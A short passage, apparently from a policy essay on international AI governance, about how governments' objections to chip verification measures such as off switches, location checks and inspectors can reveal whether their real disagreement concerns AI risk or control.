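Negotiators may therefore argue about sovereignty, backdoors or cost when their underlying disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. The objections can still be sincere, since every scheme imposes real burdens, and a government that sees little risk will find even small ones excessive. A government's response when engineers remove a burden can help show whether that burden was its main concern. If it objects to an off switch but accepts a device without one, its concern was probably control. If it instead moves on to object to the location check, and then to the inspectors, a better device is unlikely to change its mind, though new evidence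 about the risk might.
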